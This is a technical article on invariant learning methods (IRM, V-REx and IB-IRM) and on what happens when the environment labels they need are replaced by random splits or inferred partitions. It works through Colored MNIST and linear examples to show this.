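# Invariant learning without environment labels: random partitions, inferred environments and penalty weights in IRM, V-REx and IB-IRM

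## The three objectives and what they need from environments

Invariant learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train models to keep working when the conditions that produce their data change. They compare groups of training examples gathered under different conditions, such as scans from several hospitals or wildlife photographs from several camera sites, and push the model to use features that relate to the correct answer in the same way in every group. Each group is called an *environment*, or a domain.

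Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues introduced IRM in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). Krueger, Caballero and colleagues proposed a simpler penalty, variance risk extrapolation (V-REx), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020). In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021), Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues created IB-IRM by adding to IRM a term that favours compressed representations.

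IRM, V-REx and IB-IRM all need an environment label for each training example, and most datasets don't include these labels. One can assign them at random or infer them with an algorithm, but predicting how either choice affects the trained model requires knowing what each method computes from the labels.

### Why ordinary training rewards the background

Most pictures of cows show green pasture, and most pictures of camels show desert. In the thought experiment that opens Arjovsky and colleagues' paper, a neural network trained on such pictures to tell cows from camels fails on easy images of cows on a sandy beach because it has learned to classify the landscape.

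The standard training procedure, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the model with the lowest average loss over all training examples, where the loss measures how bad a prediction is. If nearly every cow stands on grass and nearly every camel on sand, a model can reach a very low average loss by using the colour of the ground. It could also do so by using the animal's outline, but outlines are harder to extract from pixels, and nothing in the average loss favours them. ERM can therefore produce a model that relies on the ground even when training works as intended. Arjovsky and colleagues add that large networks tend to settle on the simplest solution that fits the training data, and that accidental correlations are often simpler to detect than the thing of interest.

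The evidence that the link between cows and grass is accidental lies in the differences between sets of pictures. Suppose that 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on pasture and 90% in another. The link is strong in both countries but its strength varies, while cows have the same shape in both. Pooling and shuffling the two sets destroys this evidence. Shuffling, as Arjovsky and colleagues put it, is "something that we do, not something that Nature does for us". The makers of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, for example, shuffled digits collected from different writers under different conditions so that the training and test sets would hold similar mixes of writers.

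### Environments, invariant features and spurious features

An environment, stated exactly, is a set of training examples that one treats as independent draws from a single joint distribution $P_e(X, Y)$ of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. The subscript $e$ names the environment. A *partition* assigns every training example to one environment. The *risk* of a model $f$ in environment $e$ is its expected loss there, which in practice means its average loss over the examples assigned to $e$:

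$$R_e(f) = \frac{1}{n_e} \sum_{i \,:\, e_i = e} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the input and label of example $i$, $e_i$ is the environment the partition assigns to it, $n_e$ is the number of examples in environment $e$, and $\ell$ is the loss. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, write the risk this way to show that the partition only determines which examples are averaged together. Two random halves of a large dataset follow the same distribution, so their average losses estimate the same number and differ only by sampling noise.

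The aim is a model whose risk stays low in the worst environment that might turn up, including environments absent from the training data. Without some assumption about how new environments resemble old ones, no method can achieve this. IRM and its relatives assume that some features of the input keep a fixed relation to the label. These are the *invariant features*. If $\Phi(X)$ stands for the features that a model extracts from an input, then $\Phi$ is invariant when

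$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \Phi(X) = h,\ e_1] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \Phi(X) = h,\ e_2]$$

for every feature value $h$ and every pair of environments. In words: among all examples with the same feature value, the average label is the same wherever the examples come from. Creager and colleagues call this the Environment Invariance Constraint. A *spurious feature* also predicts the label in the training data, but its relation to the label changes from one environment to another.

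A small regression problem from the IRM paper puts numbers on the difference. A quantity $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ in turn causes $X_2$:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

where $\mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$. There are two training environments, with $\sigma^2$ equal to 10 in one and 20 in the other. A least-squares regression of $Y$ on $X_1$ alone gives the coefficient 1 in both. A regression on both variables gives $X_1$ the coefficient $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $X_2$ the coefficient $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$: about 0.09 and 0.91 where $\sigma^2$ is 10, about 0.05 and 0.95 where it is 20. So least squares puts nearly all its weight on $X_2$, an effect of the thing to be predicted, because $X_2$ is the less noisy guide to $Y$. In a new environment where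 something fixes $X_2$ at one million, the prediction is off by roughly a million. The regression on $X_1$ does not notice.

Invariance alone is not enough, because a model that ignores its input and always gives the same answer can satisfy it. Every objective below therefore keeps the risk in its formula and adds invariance as a constraint or a penalty.

### Colored MNIST

The standard test case for these methods is Colored MNIST, a two-class problem that Arjovsky and colleagues built from the MNIST digits. They give each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, then flip it with probability 0.25 to get the final label. They copy the final label into a colour code, flip the code with a probability that depends on the environment, and paint the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0. The probability of flipping the colour code is 0.2 in one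 training environment, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment.

| | Training environment A | Training environment B | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape agrees with the label | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour agrees with the label | 80% | 90% | 10% |

Shape is the invariant feature and colour is the spurious one. The label noise makes the problem hard because it limits any rule based on shape to 75% accuracy, while a rule based on colour can do better in training.

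A classifier's 0-1 risk is the share of its predictions that are wrong. A classifier that looks only at shape has risk 0.25 in both training environments. One that looks only at colour has risk 0.20 in A and 0.10 in B, or 0.15 on average if the two environments are equally large, so ERM selects the colour classifier. ERM would still favour colour if the classifier could use both cues. When shape and colour point to different labels, colour is right about 65% of the time in the pooled training data (assuming that the two labels are equally common), so the most accurate rule on that data follows colour for every image. In the test environment, that rule is wrong on 90% of images.

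Real networks behave much like this sketch. The ERM network of Arjovsky and colleagues reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% at test. Their IRM network reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% at test, while a network that saw only grey images reached 73.0% at test. The IRM result has a large caveat because, as Ahuja and colleagues point out, the experimenters used data from the test environment to help choose the network's settings.

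### IRM, a problem with two levels

IRM treats a model as two parts, a representation $\Phi$ that turns an input into features and a classifier $w$ that turns the features into a prediction. The composite $w \circ \Phi$ is the whole model. The objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \ \sum_{e} R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every training environment } e$$

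The outer level minimises the total risk. The inner level requires that no other classifier $\bar w$ on top of the same features has a lower risk than $w$ in any single environment.

On Colored MNIST, the constraint separates colour from shape provided the loss depends on confidence. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, penalises a model that assigns 90% probability to labels that are correct 80% of the time. If $\Phi$ extracts colour, the best classifier for environment A assigns 80% probability to the label associated with the colour, and the best for B assigns 90%, so no single $w$ is best in both. If $\Phi$ extracts shape, the best probability is 75% in both environments, and one $w$ works for both. Under the 0-1 risk, predicting the label associated with the colour is the best use of colour in both A and B, so the colour classifier also passes the constraint. IRM therefore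 needs environments that differ in the best predicted probability; a difference in the number of mistakes is not enough.

The problem is awkward to solve as written because each constraint contains its own optimisation, which would have to be rerun every time $\Phi$ changes. Arjovsky and colleagues turn it into a usable loss in a few steps.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* first replaces the hard constraint with a penalty for how far $w$ is from optimal in each environment. The natural measure is the distance between $w$ and the environment's own best classifier, but this distance can be discontinuous at the invariant solution. In the regression problem above, suppose the representation scales $X_2$ by a factor $c$, so that $c = 0$ is the invariant solution. As $c$ approaches zero, the best classifier needs an ever larger coefficient to compensate for the shrinking feature, and the distance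 jumps at $c = 0$, the point that training should reach. The paper therefore measures how far $w$ violates the equations that hold at an optimum, a quantity that changes smoothly and vanishes at $c = 0$.

One loophole remains. Dividing the features by some number and multiplying $w$ by the same number leaves every prediction unchanged, yet it can drive the penalty towards zero. The remedy is to fix $w$ in advance and train only $\Phi$. For linear models they prove that a single fixed number is enough, and they choose 1.0. The representation then becomes the entire model, and the loss, which they call IRMv1, reads

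$$\sum_{e} \Big( R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \, \big\lVert \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, R_e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\rVert^2 \Big)$$

The symbol $\nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}$ denotes the gradient with respect to $w$, evaluated at $w = 1.0$. Here it gives the rate at which the risk in environment $e$ changes as the factor multiplying all the model's outputs increases from 1. The penalty weight $\lambda \geq 0$ sets the weight given to invariance relative to accuracy. Creager and colleagues write the same objective with the norm unsquared, so a value of $\lambda$ does not carry over between the two versions.

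With a single output and cross-entropy one can work the gradient out by hand. Let the model's raw output be $+a$ or $-a$ depending on the cue, so that the model states the confidence $s(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$, and let $p_e$ be the share of images in environment $e$ on which the cue agrees with the label. The gradient is then

$$a\,\big(s(a) - p_e\big)$$

that is, stated confidence minus actual accuracy, times the size of the output. A colour model fitted to the pooled data states 85% confidence, which corresponds to an $a$ of about 1.73. Its gradient is about +0.087 in environment A, where it is overconfident, and about −0.087 in B, where it is underconfident. A shape model states 75% and has gradient zero in both.

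The two colour gradients cancel when averaged over the pooled data, because a model fitted to that data has no gradient left there. IRMv1 squares each environment's gradient before adding them up, which keeps them from cancelling in the penalty, but only if the partition puts images with different colour agreement into different environments.

Squaring the gradient also introduces bias when the gradient is estimated from small random batches, because the square of a noisy estimate is too large on average, even when the true gradient is zero. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore draw two batches from the same environment and multiply the gradient from one by the gradient from the other, which gives an unbiased estimate of the square.

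"Invariant Risk Minimization" proves that, for linear problems, invariance across the training environments extends to all environments if there are enough training environments and they differ from one another in a precise algebraic sense. The number required grows with the dimension of the data. The paper has no such proof for neural networks, where IRM has theoretical limits even with correct environments. Two environments are enough on Colored MNIST.

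### V-REx and the running example

Krueger and colleagues dispense with gradients and compare the risks themselves. If a model relies on a cue whose reliability varies, its risk will usually vary too. Their loss is

$$\sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e(\theta) + \beta \, \mathrm{Var}\big(\{R_1(\theta), \dots, R_m(\theta)\}\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $m$ is the number of environments and $\beta$, zero or larger, is the penalty weight. With $\beta = 0$ and environments of equal size the loss is that of ERM. As $\beta$ grows without limit, only models with equal risk in every environment remain acceptable. From the partition V-REx needs $m$ numbers, one average loss per environment.

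Apply it to the two candidates, using the mean of the risks in place of the sum. Colour has the risks 0.20 and 0.10. Their mean is 0.15 and their variance is $0.05^2 = 0.0025$. Shape has 0.25 twice, so its mean is 0.25 and its variance zero. V-REx prefers shape when

$$0.15 + 0.0025\,\beta > 0.25, \quad \text{that is, when } \beta > 40$$

Below 40 the method settles on colour, with perfectly good environments to hand.

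The threshold of 40 depends on whether the risks are averaged or summed and on how the variance is computed, so a value of $\beta$ is hard to interpret without the code used with it. With summed risks, as in the published formula, the gap between the candidates doubles to 0.20 and the threshold rises to 80. Many software libraries compute the variance by dividing by $m-1$ instead of $m$, which for two environments doubles the variance and halves either threshold.

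The example counts mistakes, but networks minimise cross-entropy because the count of mistakes has no useful gradient. If we repeat the comparison with mean cross-entropy risks, and set each candidate's confidence to suit the pooled data, the threshold falls from 40 to about 19. But a colour network can also lower its confidence during training, which brings its two risks closer together and raises its average loss. At the confidence that minimises its penalised loss, it has a lower penalised loss than the shape network until $\beta$ reaches about 45. A real network can also mix the two cues, so we should expect it to drift away from colour as $\beta$ rises and not switch at a single value. When Krueger and colleagues trained networks on Colored MNIST at several values of $\beta$, higher values gave more even performance across test sets with different mixtures of colour and label.

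Moving from colour to shape raises the training risk in both environments, and raises the average from 0.15 to 0.25. V-REx can choose shape despite this increase. Group DRO, which minimises the risk of the worst group, picks colour because its worst risk is 0.20, compared with 0.25 for shape. Group DRO protects against mixtures of the environments already seen, and colour agrees with the label at least 80% of the time in every mixture of A and B.

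Another variant from the same paper, minimax REx, goes beyond mixtures by allowing negative weights. If environment A has weight 1.5 and environment B has weight −0.5, the colour classifier's combined risk is $1.5 \times 0.20 - 0.5 \times 0.10 = 0.25$, the same as the shape classifier's. These weights describe a hypothetical environment, beyond A on the line from B through A, in which colour agrees with the label 75% of the time. Further along that line, shape has the lower risk. V-REx has the same purpose, and Krueger and colleagues found it simpler, more stable and more effective.

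Equal risks are a reasonable target only if the task is equally hard in every environment. In the earlier regression with $\sigma^2$ of 10 and 20, the correct predictor, $X_1$ with coefficient 1, has a mean squared error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, because the label is noisier there. The variance of the two risks is 25, so V-REx penalises the correct predictor. IRM does not, since the best coefficient on $X_1$ is 1 in both environments. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a model that has learned too little from inherently noisy data, and that IRM succeeded and REx did poorly on synthetic problems where label noise varied between environments.

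"Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation" claims that V-REx has an advantage over IRM when both the mix of inputs and the reliability of the spurious feature differ between environments. V-REx beat IRM on three variants of Colored MNIST, where the training environments also differed in the proportions of classes, digits or shades of colour. IRM still did worse after a random search over 340 of its settings at each level of imbalance.

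The theoretical support for the variance penalty is less clear. Krueger and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, exactly equal risks identify the causes of the label if the data include three distinct interventions on every input variable. Few real datasets could meet this condition. In *Risk Variance Penalization*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) judged that the motivation and function of V-REx had not been verified theoretically, and proposed a slightly different penalty to provide that verification.

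### The classification problems that led to IB-IRM

The label noise in Colored MNIST is artificial. Ahuja and colleagues start from an earlier finding about a variant without this noise, in which the digit fully determines the label and colour is only correlated with the digit. IRM beat ERM by about 50 percentage points on the original version but did no better than ERM on the noise-free variant.

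They attribute the difference to how much the invariant features reveal about the label. In the original, shape leaves some uncertainty about the label and colour carries extra information about it, so the invariant features are *partially informative*. In the variant, colour adds nothing once the digit is known, so the invariant features are *fully informative*. Most image datasets labelled by people are like the variant, since annotators look at the animal and not at the grass, so a method that fails in the fully informative case will fail on many of the datasets people would want to use it on.

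A problem with two binary features shows how the failure comes about. The invariant feature $x_{\text{inv}}$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and equals the label. The spurious feature $x_{\text{spu}}$ equals $x_{\text{inv}}$ with a probability $p_e$ above one half that differs between environments. Consider linear classifiers that predict 1 when

$$w_{\text{inv}}\, x_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{spu}}\, x_{\text{spu}} - \tfrac{1}{2}(w_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{spu}}) \ge 0$$

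Every classifier with $w_{\text{inv}} > |w_{\text{spu}}|$ makes no mistakes in any training environment. It is therefore optimal in each one and satisfies IRM's constraint, even if it gives the spurious feature considerable weight. Even infinitely many training environments do not help. Suppose the weights are $w_{\text{inv}} = 1.5$ and $w_{\text{spu}} = 0.5$, and the spurious feature, such as greenness, takes the value 3 in a new environment. For an example with $x_{\text{inv}} = 0$, the left side is $0.5 \cdot 3 - 1 = 0.5$, so the classifier wrongly predicts 1.

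The general theorems follow the same pattern. Ahuja and colleagues first prove that in linear classification with cleanly separated invariant features, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee success if those features may take values at test time that never occurred in training. Linear regression does not require the invariant features to stay within the range covered in training. In classification, when the invariant features do stay within that range, ERM and IRM both succeed if the combinations of invariant and spurious values stay within it too, even if the methods rely on the spurious features. Both fail if the spurious features leave their training range.

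To choose among the many error-free classifiers they borrow the information bottleneck, the principle that a representation should keep what is relevant to the label and discard as much else about the input as possible. The amount that a representation retains about its input is their mutual information, $I(X; \Phi(X))$. A trained network gives the same features every time it receives the same input, so the uncertainty about $\Phi(X)$ that remains once one knows $X$ is zero. As Deng and Jia (2022), in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, set out, this gives

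$$I(X; \Phi(X)) = H(\Phi(X)) - H(\Phi(X) \mid X) = H(\Phi(X))$$

where $H$ is the entropy, the average number of bits needed to record the features. To compress a deterministic representation is therefore to lower its entropy.

In the problem with two binary features, a representation that keeps both has an entropy of 1 bit plus the entropy of their disagreement, for a total of about 1.47 bits when $p_e$ is 0.9. A representation that keeps only one feature has an entropy of 1 bit. Only the invariant feature allows error-free prediction on its own, so the bottleneck selects it.

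Compression can also mislead. Ahuja and colleagues construct a case in which the label depends on whether two invariant bits differ, with some noise, while a single spurious bit copies the label more reliably than the invariant bits predict it. The invariant pair takes 2 bits to record, the spurious bit at most 1, and the bottleneck alone would keep the spurious one. Here the invariance constraint has to rule it out. IB-IRM accordingly keeps both:

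$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \ \sum_e h_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{m}\sum_e R_e(w \circ \Phi) \le r_{\text{th}}, \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e$$

Here $h_e$ is the entropy of the model's output in environment $e$, and $r_{\text{th}}$ is the highest average risk allowed. IB-IRM selects the model with the lowest entropy among those that meet this risk limit and satisfy IRM's invariance constraint. Without the invariance constraint, the objective is IB-ERM.

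Under the assumptions of "Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization", IB-ERM and IB-IRM both solve the linear classification problem with fully informative features, where ERM and IRM fail. In linear regression with partially informative features, IRM and IB-IRM succeed while ERM and IB-ERM fail. "Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization" recommends IB-IRM as the pragmatic default because it is the only method that works in both situations, and it is usually impossible to tell which one applies to a dataset. Deng and Jia later described two other situations in which both IB-IRM and IRM fail.

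### From entropy to variance

Nobody can easily minimise the entropy of a network's continuous outputs. Entropy for continuous quantities has no lower bound, so the theory adds a little independent noise to provide one, and estimating entropy from samples is difficult in any case. Ahuja and colleagues use a substitute. Of all continuous distributions with a given variance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, and its entropy rises with its variance. Holding down the variance thus holds down an upper bound on the entropy. The loss that they train with is

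$$\sum_e \Big( R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \, \big\lVert \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, R_e(w \cdot \Phi)\big\rVert^2 + \gamma \, \mathrm{Var}(\Phi) \Big)$$

The first two terms are those of IRMv1, and $\gamma$ weights the bottleneck term. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the practical form of IB-ERM, setting $\gamma = 0$ gives IRMv1, and setting both to zero gives ERM.

Variance is a cruder measure than entropy, but in the problem with two binary features, penalizing it favors the classifier that ignores the spurious feature. A classifier with weights 1 and 0 on the invariant and spurious features and one with weights 1.5 and 0.5 both place their hardest training examples at distance 0.5 from the decision boundary. With $p_e$ at 0.9, however, the output variance is 0.25 for the first and 0.925 for the second. The extra variance comes from the easy examples, which the second classifier places farther from the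 boundary.

The penalty also speeds up training. In this problem, gradient descent on the plain loss eventually approaches the ideal classifier, but very slowly. Ahuja and colleagues calculate that, for $p = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.58$, ERM's ratio of spurious to invariant weight is still at least 0.09 by the time IB-ERM's has fallen to 0.001.

The choice of examples used to compute the variance matters to anyone without environment labels. The constrained problem uses an entropy within each environment, but the practical loss uses the variance of $\Phi$ over the pooled data. The IB-IRM paper justifies the change on the grounds that the average entropy within environments can never exceed the pooled entropy, so the pooled quantity is again an upper bound. However, its experiments on Terra Incognita, a set of camera-trap photographs from four locations, depart from this formula and compute the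 penalty separately within each environment.

With environments of equal size, the pooled variance equals the average variance within environments plus the variance of the environments' mean outputs. Unlike the within-environment version, the pooled version therefore also penalises a model whose outputs are higher on average at one camera site than at another. The pooled variance does not depend on the partition, so IB-ERM with a pooled penalty can run on a dataset without environment labels.

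Where the penalty applies in the network also varies. In the theory, it applies to the final output. On the coloured digits, Ahuja and colleagues tried each of the final output and the layer just before it, and found the earlier layer much more effective. That layer has 256 dimensions in the noise-free variant.

### The two candidates under every objective

The quantities below are for the original Colored MNIST, with its hand-made environments A and B. The gradients come from the cross-entropy calculation above, the risks are error rates, and the entropies assume balanced labels.

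| Term in the loss | What it takes from the partition | Colour classifier | Shape classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk (all objectives) | nothing | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| IRMv1 penalty | one gradient per environment | +0.087 and −0.087 | 0 and 0 |
| V-REx penalty | the variance of the risks | 0.0025 | 0 |
| Bottleneck, pooled | nothing | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The bottleneck penalty cannot distinguish colour from shape, since each takes one bit to record. Replacing entropy with variance does not help, because a model that uses colour has lower training cross-entropy than one that uses shape when their outputs have equal variance.

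In experiments by Ahuja and colleagues, the benefit of the invariance penalty varied by dataset. On the original Colored MNIST, with settings tuned on data from the test environment, IB-ERM had a test accuracy of 50.2%, which is chance level, while IRM reached 67.0% and IB-IRM 67.7%. On a noise-free, ten-class variant, tuned only on data from the training environments, ERM reached 60.3% and IRM 61.5%, while IB-ERM and IB-IRM both reached 71.8%. On Terra Incognita, IB-ERM reached 56.4% and IB-IRM 54.1%, each with a standard deviation of about two points over three runs, so the invariance penalty brought no visible benefit there.

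The information bottleneck term in IB-IRM is the only term that works without a partition. It helps when the label depends on the object alone, but not when the spurious feature carries information about the label that the object lacks. In the second case, IB-IRM relies on the gradients from each environment, as IRM does, and V-REx relies on the risks from each environment.

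## Splitting the training data at random

The simplest way to supply missing environment labels is to shuffle the training examples, split them into any number $m$ of equal groups and treat each group as an environment. One can keep the same split throughout training or draw a new one at every epoch or step. One can also stratify by class, shuffling and splitting each class separately so that every group gets an equal share of it.

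The usual reason for splitting the training data at random is probably that no better partition is available. Creager and colleagues point to settings where information about environments is unavailable or not clearly identified. Code for invariant learning generally takes a list of environments as input, and a random partition lets it run. Some algorithms that infer environments, such as XRM, also use random halves, but for a different purpose.

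Random groups also make a good control. *Context is Environment* (2023) tests ICRM, a method that shows the model other examples from the same environment as context for each prediction. In the control, the context examples come from all the training environments pooled. ICRM beat its control on FEMNIST, which contains handwritten characters sorted by writer, and on Rotated MNIST. The two performed about equally on Camelyon17, which contains tissue images, and on Tiny ImageNet-C, so the environment labels contributed little there. The same control works for IRM or V-REx. If random groups give the same improvement over ERM as the real ones, the improvement did not come from the environments.

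### More groups do not help

Arjovsky and colleagues write that two random subsets of a large dataset are not diverse environments, because both follow the same distribution. They also warn that splitting the data by an arbitrary variable, though it can produce diverse groups, may introduce new spurious correlations and destroy the invariance one hoped to find. An extreme case is a split by label, which puts all the cows in one group and all the camels in the other. Within each group the best prediction is then a constant, so the animal's shape no longer helps.

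Their theorem for linear problems shows why using more random groups does not help. Each environment contributes one vector, computed from the covariances of the inputs with one another and with the noise in the label. If the data have $d$ dimensions and the representation keeps $r$ of them, the theorem requires the vectors to span more than $d - r$ dimensions. Random groups share one distribution, so they all contribute the same vector, which spans at most one dimension however many groups there are. This is too few if the representation discards even one direction, because the vectors must then span at least two dimensions.

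In a finite sample, the vectors differ slightly because of sampling noise, so the condition may look satisfied. The theorem concerns the underlying distributions, so these differences do not satisfy the condition.

### What V-REx has left to penalise

Take a model chosen without reference to the split, and let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of its loss across individual training examples. The average of $n$ randomly chosen losses varies around the overall average with a variance of roughly $\sigma^2/n$. For $m$ random groups of $n$ examples each, the expected V-REx penalty, before multiplication by $\beta$, is

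$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(R_1, \dots, R_m)\big] = \frac{m-1}{m} \cdot \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

The factor $(m-1)/m$ appears because the variance measures the spread around the groups' own mean. Dividing by $m-1$ instead of $m$ when computing the variance removes it. The penalty is inversely proportional to the group size, and it contains no information about environments because $\sigma^2$ is a property of the pooled data.

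Suppose we pool the 50,000 Colored MNIST images from environments A and B without their environment labels and split them at random into two groups of 25,000. Colour agrees with the class label on about 85% of the images in each group, and shape on about 75%. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the loss of a classifier with error rate $q$ has variance $\sigma^2 = q(1-q)$, which is 0.1275 for colour and 0.1875 for shape. Dividing $\sigma^2$ by 50,000 gives the expected variance of the two groups' risks.

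| | Colour classifier | Shape classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Variance of the risks, environments A and B | 0.0025 | 0 |
| Expected variance, two random groups of 25,000 | 0.0000026 | 0.0000038 |

With the hand-made environments, the V-REx objective was lower for shape than for colour once $\beta$ exceeded 40. With random groups, its expected value is $0.15 + 0.0000026\,\beta$ for colour and $0.25 + 0.0000038\,\beta$ for shape. Colour has both the lower risk and the lower expected penalty, so its expected objective is lower at every $\beta$, and the gap grows as $\beta$ rises. In general, $q(1-q)$ rises with the error rate $q$ when $q$ is below one half, so a less accurate classifier also has a noisier risk.

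Stratifying by class would not change these figures, because each cue is wrong equally often in both classes. In a dataset where one class is harder than the other, stratifying would make the groups even more alike by removing the chance variance that comes from unequal class proportions.

A single fixed split can depart from the expectation. The two classifiers make their mistakes independently, and in about 44% of random splits the shape classifier has the smaller variance. With a very large $\beta$, the split would then determine which classifier is preferred. A real network also has easier ways to satisfy the penalty than switching to shape. The colour classifier's error rates in the two groups typically differ by about 0.3 percentage points, or some 80 images out of 25,000, compared with 2,500 images in the hand-made environments. A flexible network can close the smaller gap by changing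 its answers on a few dozen images.

The same conclusion holds for cross-entropy, though the arithmetic is more complicated. For a model with output $+a$ or $-a$, a wrong cue raises the loss on an image by $a$, so if the cue is wrong on a fraction $q$ of images, the variance of the loss is $a^2 q(1-q)$. At the confidence levels that best fit the pooled data, colour now has the larger variance, because the colour model is more confident. But for any shape model, a colour model with the same $a$ has both a lower average loss and a lower variance. The penalty does favour a smaller $a$, which means less confident predictions from the same cue.

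### IRMv1 and the size of the outputs

The gradient $g_e$ that IRMv1 squares in each environment reflects, as Choe, Ham and Park put it in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), how much the representation could be improved by rescaling itself. Write $\bar g$ for the gradient on the pooled data and $\tau^2$ for the variance of the gradient across individual examples. The mean of several squares equals the square of their mean plus their variance, so for random groups

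$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{e} g_e^2\Big] = \bar g^{\,2} + \frac{m-1}{m}\cdot\frac{\tau^2}{n}$$

The first term is zero for any model whose confidence matches its accuracy on the pooled data, whether it relies on colour with 85% confidence or on shape with 75% confidence.

The second term is the sampling noise. The gradient for one image is $a(s(a)-1)$ if the cue is right and $a\,s(a)$ if it is wrong. These values differ by $a$, so $\tau^2 = a^2 q(1-q)$, the same expression as for V-REx. For the colour model, the expected penalty on two random groups is about 0.0000077, nearly a thousand times smaller than the 0.0075 in environments A and B.

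The figure for the shape model is 0.0000045, lower than for colour, but only because the shape model is less confident. This difference would make up for shape's higher cross-entropy only if $\lambda$ exceeded roughly 44,000. A model that always outputs zero has no penalty, and its penalised loss is lower than the shape model's once $\lambda$ passes about 29,000 and lower than the colour model's once it passes about 35,000. As $\lambda$ rises, training should therefore move from the colour model to the zero model without passing through the shape model.

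This noise term can disappear if the data are split afresh at every step. The two batches in Arjovsky and colleagues' unbiased estimator are then independent batches of pooled data, and the expected product of their gradients is $\bar g^{\,2}$. The ERM solution has the lowest possible risk and a penalty of zero, so it minimises the whole objective at every $\lambda$.

### IB-IRM becomes IB-ERM

A random partition leaves IB-IRM's pooled bottleneck term unchanged. The version that measures variance within each environment changes very little, because random groups have nearly equal mean outputs. IB-IRM on a random partition is therefore IB-ERM plus the weak IRMv1 penalty just described. For the two-cue models, that penalty also resembles a bottleneck, because the sampling noise is a small multiple of $a^2$, which is the models' output variance when the outputs are balanced.

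IB-IRM may well beat ERM under these conditions, but that wouldn't show that invariance produced the gain, because compression can produce large gains by itself. On a version of the COCO image dataset, Ahuja and colleagues measured 22.7% accuracy for ERM, 31.7% for IB-ERM and only 25.1% for IB-IRM, which was given real environments. In one of their synthetic problems with three environments, modelled on the cows and camels, the classification error was 0.42 for ERM, 0.45 for IRM and zero for both IB-ERM and IB-IRM.

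A gain over ERM does not necessarily mean that the model has found the right feature. On the original Colored MNIST, IB-ERM performed at chance but still scored 33 points above ERM. When colour misleads on 90% of images, a model improves its score just by no longer relying on colour. The fair comparison for IB-IRM on random groups is IB-ERM with an equally well-tuned $\gamma$, because if the two perform alike, the partition contributed nothing.

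### Small groups and minibatches

The figures so far assume groups of 25,000, but training code usually estimates each environment's risk from a minibatch. With two random batches of 32 images, the expected variance of the error rates is about 0.0020 for colour and 0.0029 for shape. Both are close to the variance of 0.0025 that the real difference between A and B produces for colour. Someone watching the penalty during training could easily take its size as a sign that the groups differ.

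At this batch size the penalty is no longer negligible, and it acts as a regulariser, a term that discourages extreme solutions whatever the environments are. When the colour model is trained with cross-entropy on two random batches of 32, with $\beta = 1{,}000$, the confidence that minimises its expected loss drops from 85% to about 52%. But its answer to every image stays the same, so it is still wrong 90% of the time in the test environment.

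In a network that combines many cues, such shrinkage could shift some weight from one cue to another, as weight decay can. Noise in the penalty may also change training. Either effect could raise test accuracy on some dataset, so a small gain from random groups is quite possible. Before attributing that gain to invariant learning, one should try ERM with stronger weight decay or a direct penalty on confident outputs.

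Minibatch noise also makes genuine environments harder to use. In A and B, the expected variance computed on batches of 32 is about 0.0044 for colour and 0.0029 for shape, which raises the $\beta$ above which shape has the lower penalised loss from 40 to about 66. Splitting a fixed dataset into more groups also increases the noise, because each group is smaller. With the 50,000 images, using ten random groups instead of two multiplies the expected chance variance by nine.

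### Experiments that vary the gap

A random partition is the limiting case of increasingly similar environments. Choe and colleagues approached this limit gradually on Colored MNIST. They split the 50,000 training images at random into two groups, then coloured the groups with different probabilities of a mismatch between colour and label. The two probabilities always averaged 0.2, so only the gap between them changed. They note that when the gap is zero, no algorithm can distinguish the invariant correlation from the one that is "(no longer) spurious".

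IRMv1 beat ERM as soon as the gap was above zero, and its test accuracy was above chance from a gap of 0.05. Accuracy kept improving as the gap widened, and eventually came close to the 70.6% of a model given no colour information. These results are averages over ten trials. Two random groups of 25,000 with the same average mismatch would typically differ by about 0.0036, so the smallest gap at which IRMv1 beat chance was about fourteen times the gap a random split usually produces.

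A second experiment by Choe and colleagues is even more relevant to random splits. They kept the colour gap at 0.1 but also made the reliability of shape differ between the environments. With a shape gap of 0.05, IRMv1 still reached 70.4% accuracy. When the shape gap equalled the colour gap, accuracy was close to 50%, and with larger shape gaps the model relied more on colour. IRMv1 apparently relies more on whichever cue varies less between environments. In a random split, both cues vary only by chance, and shape is slightly more likely to vary more because it is noisier.

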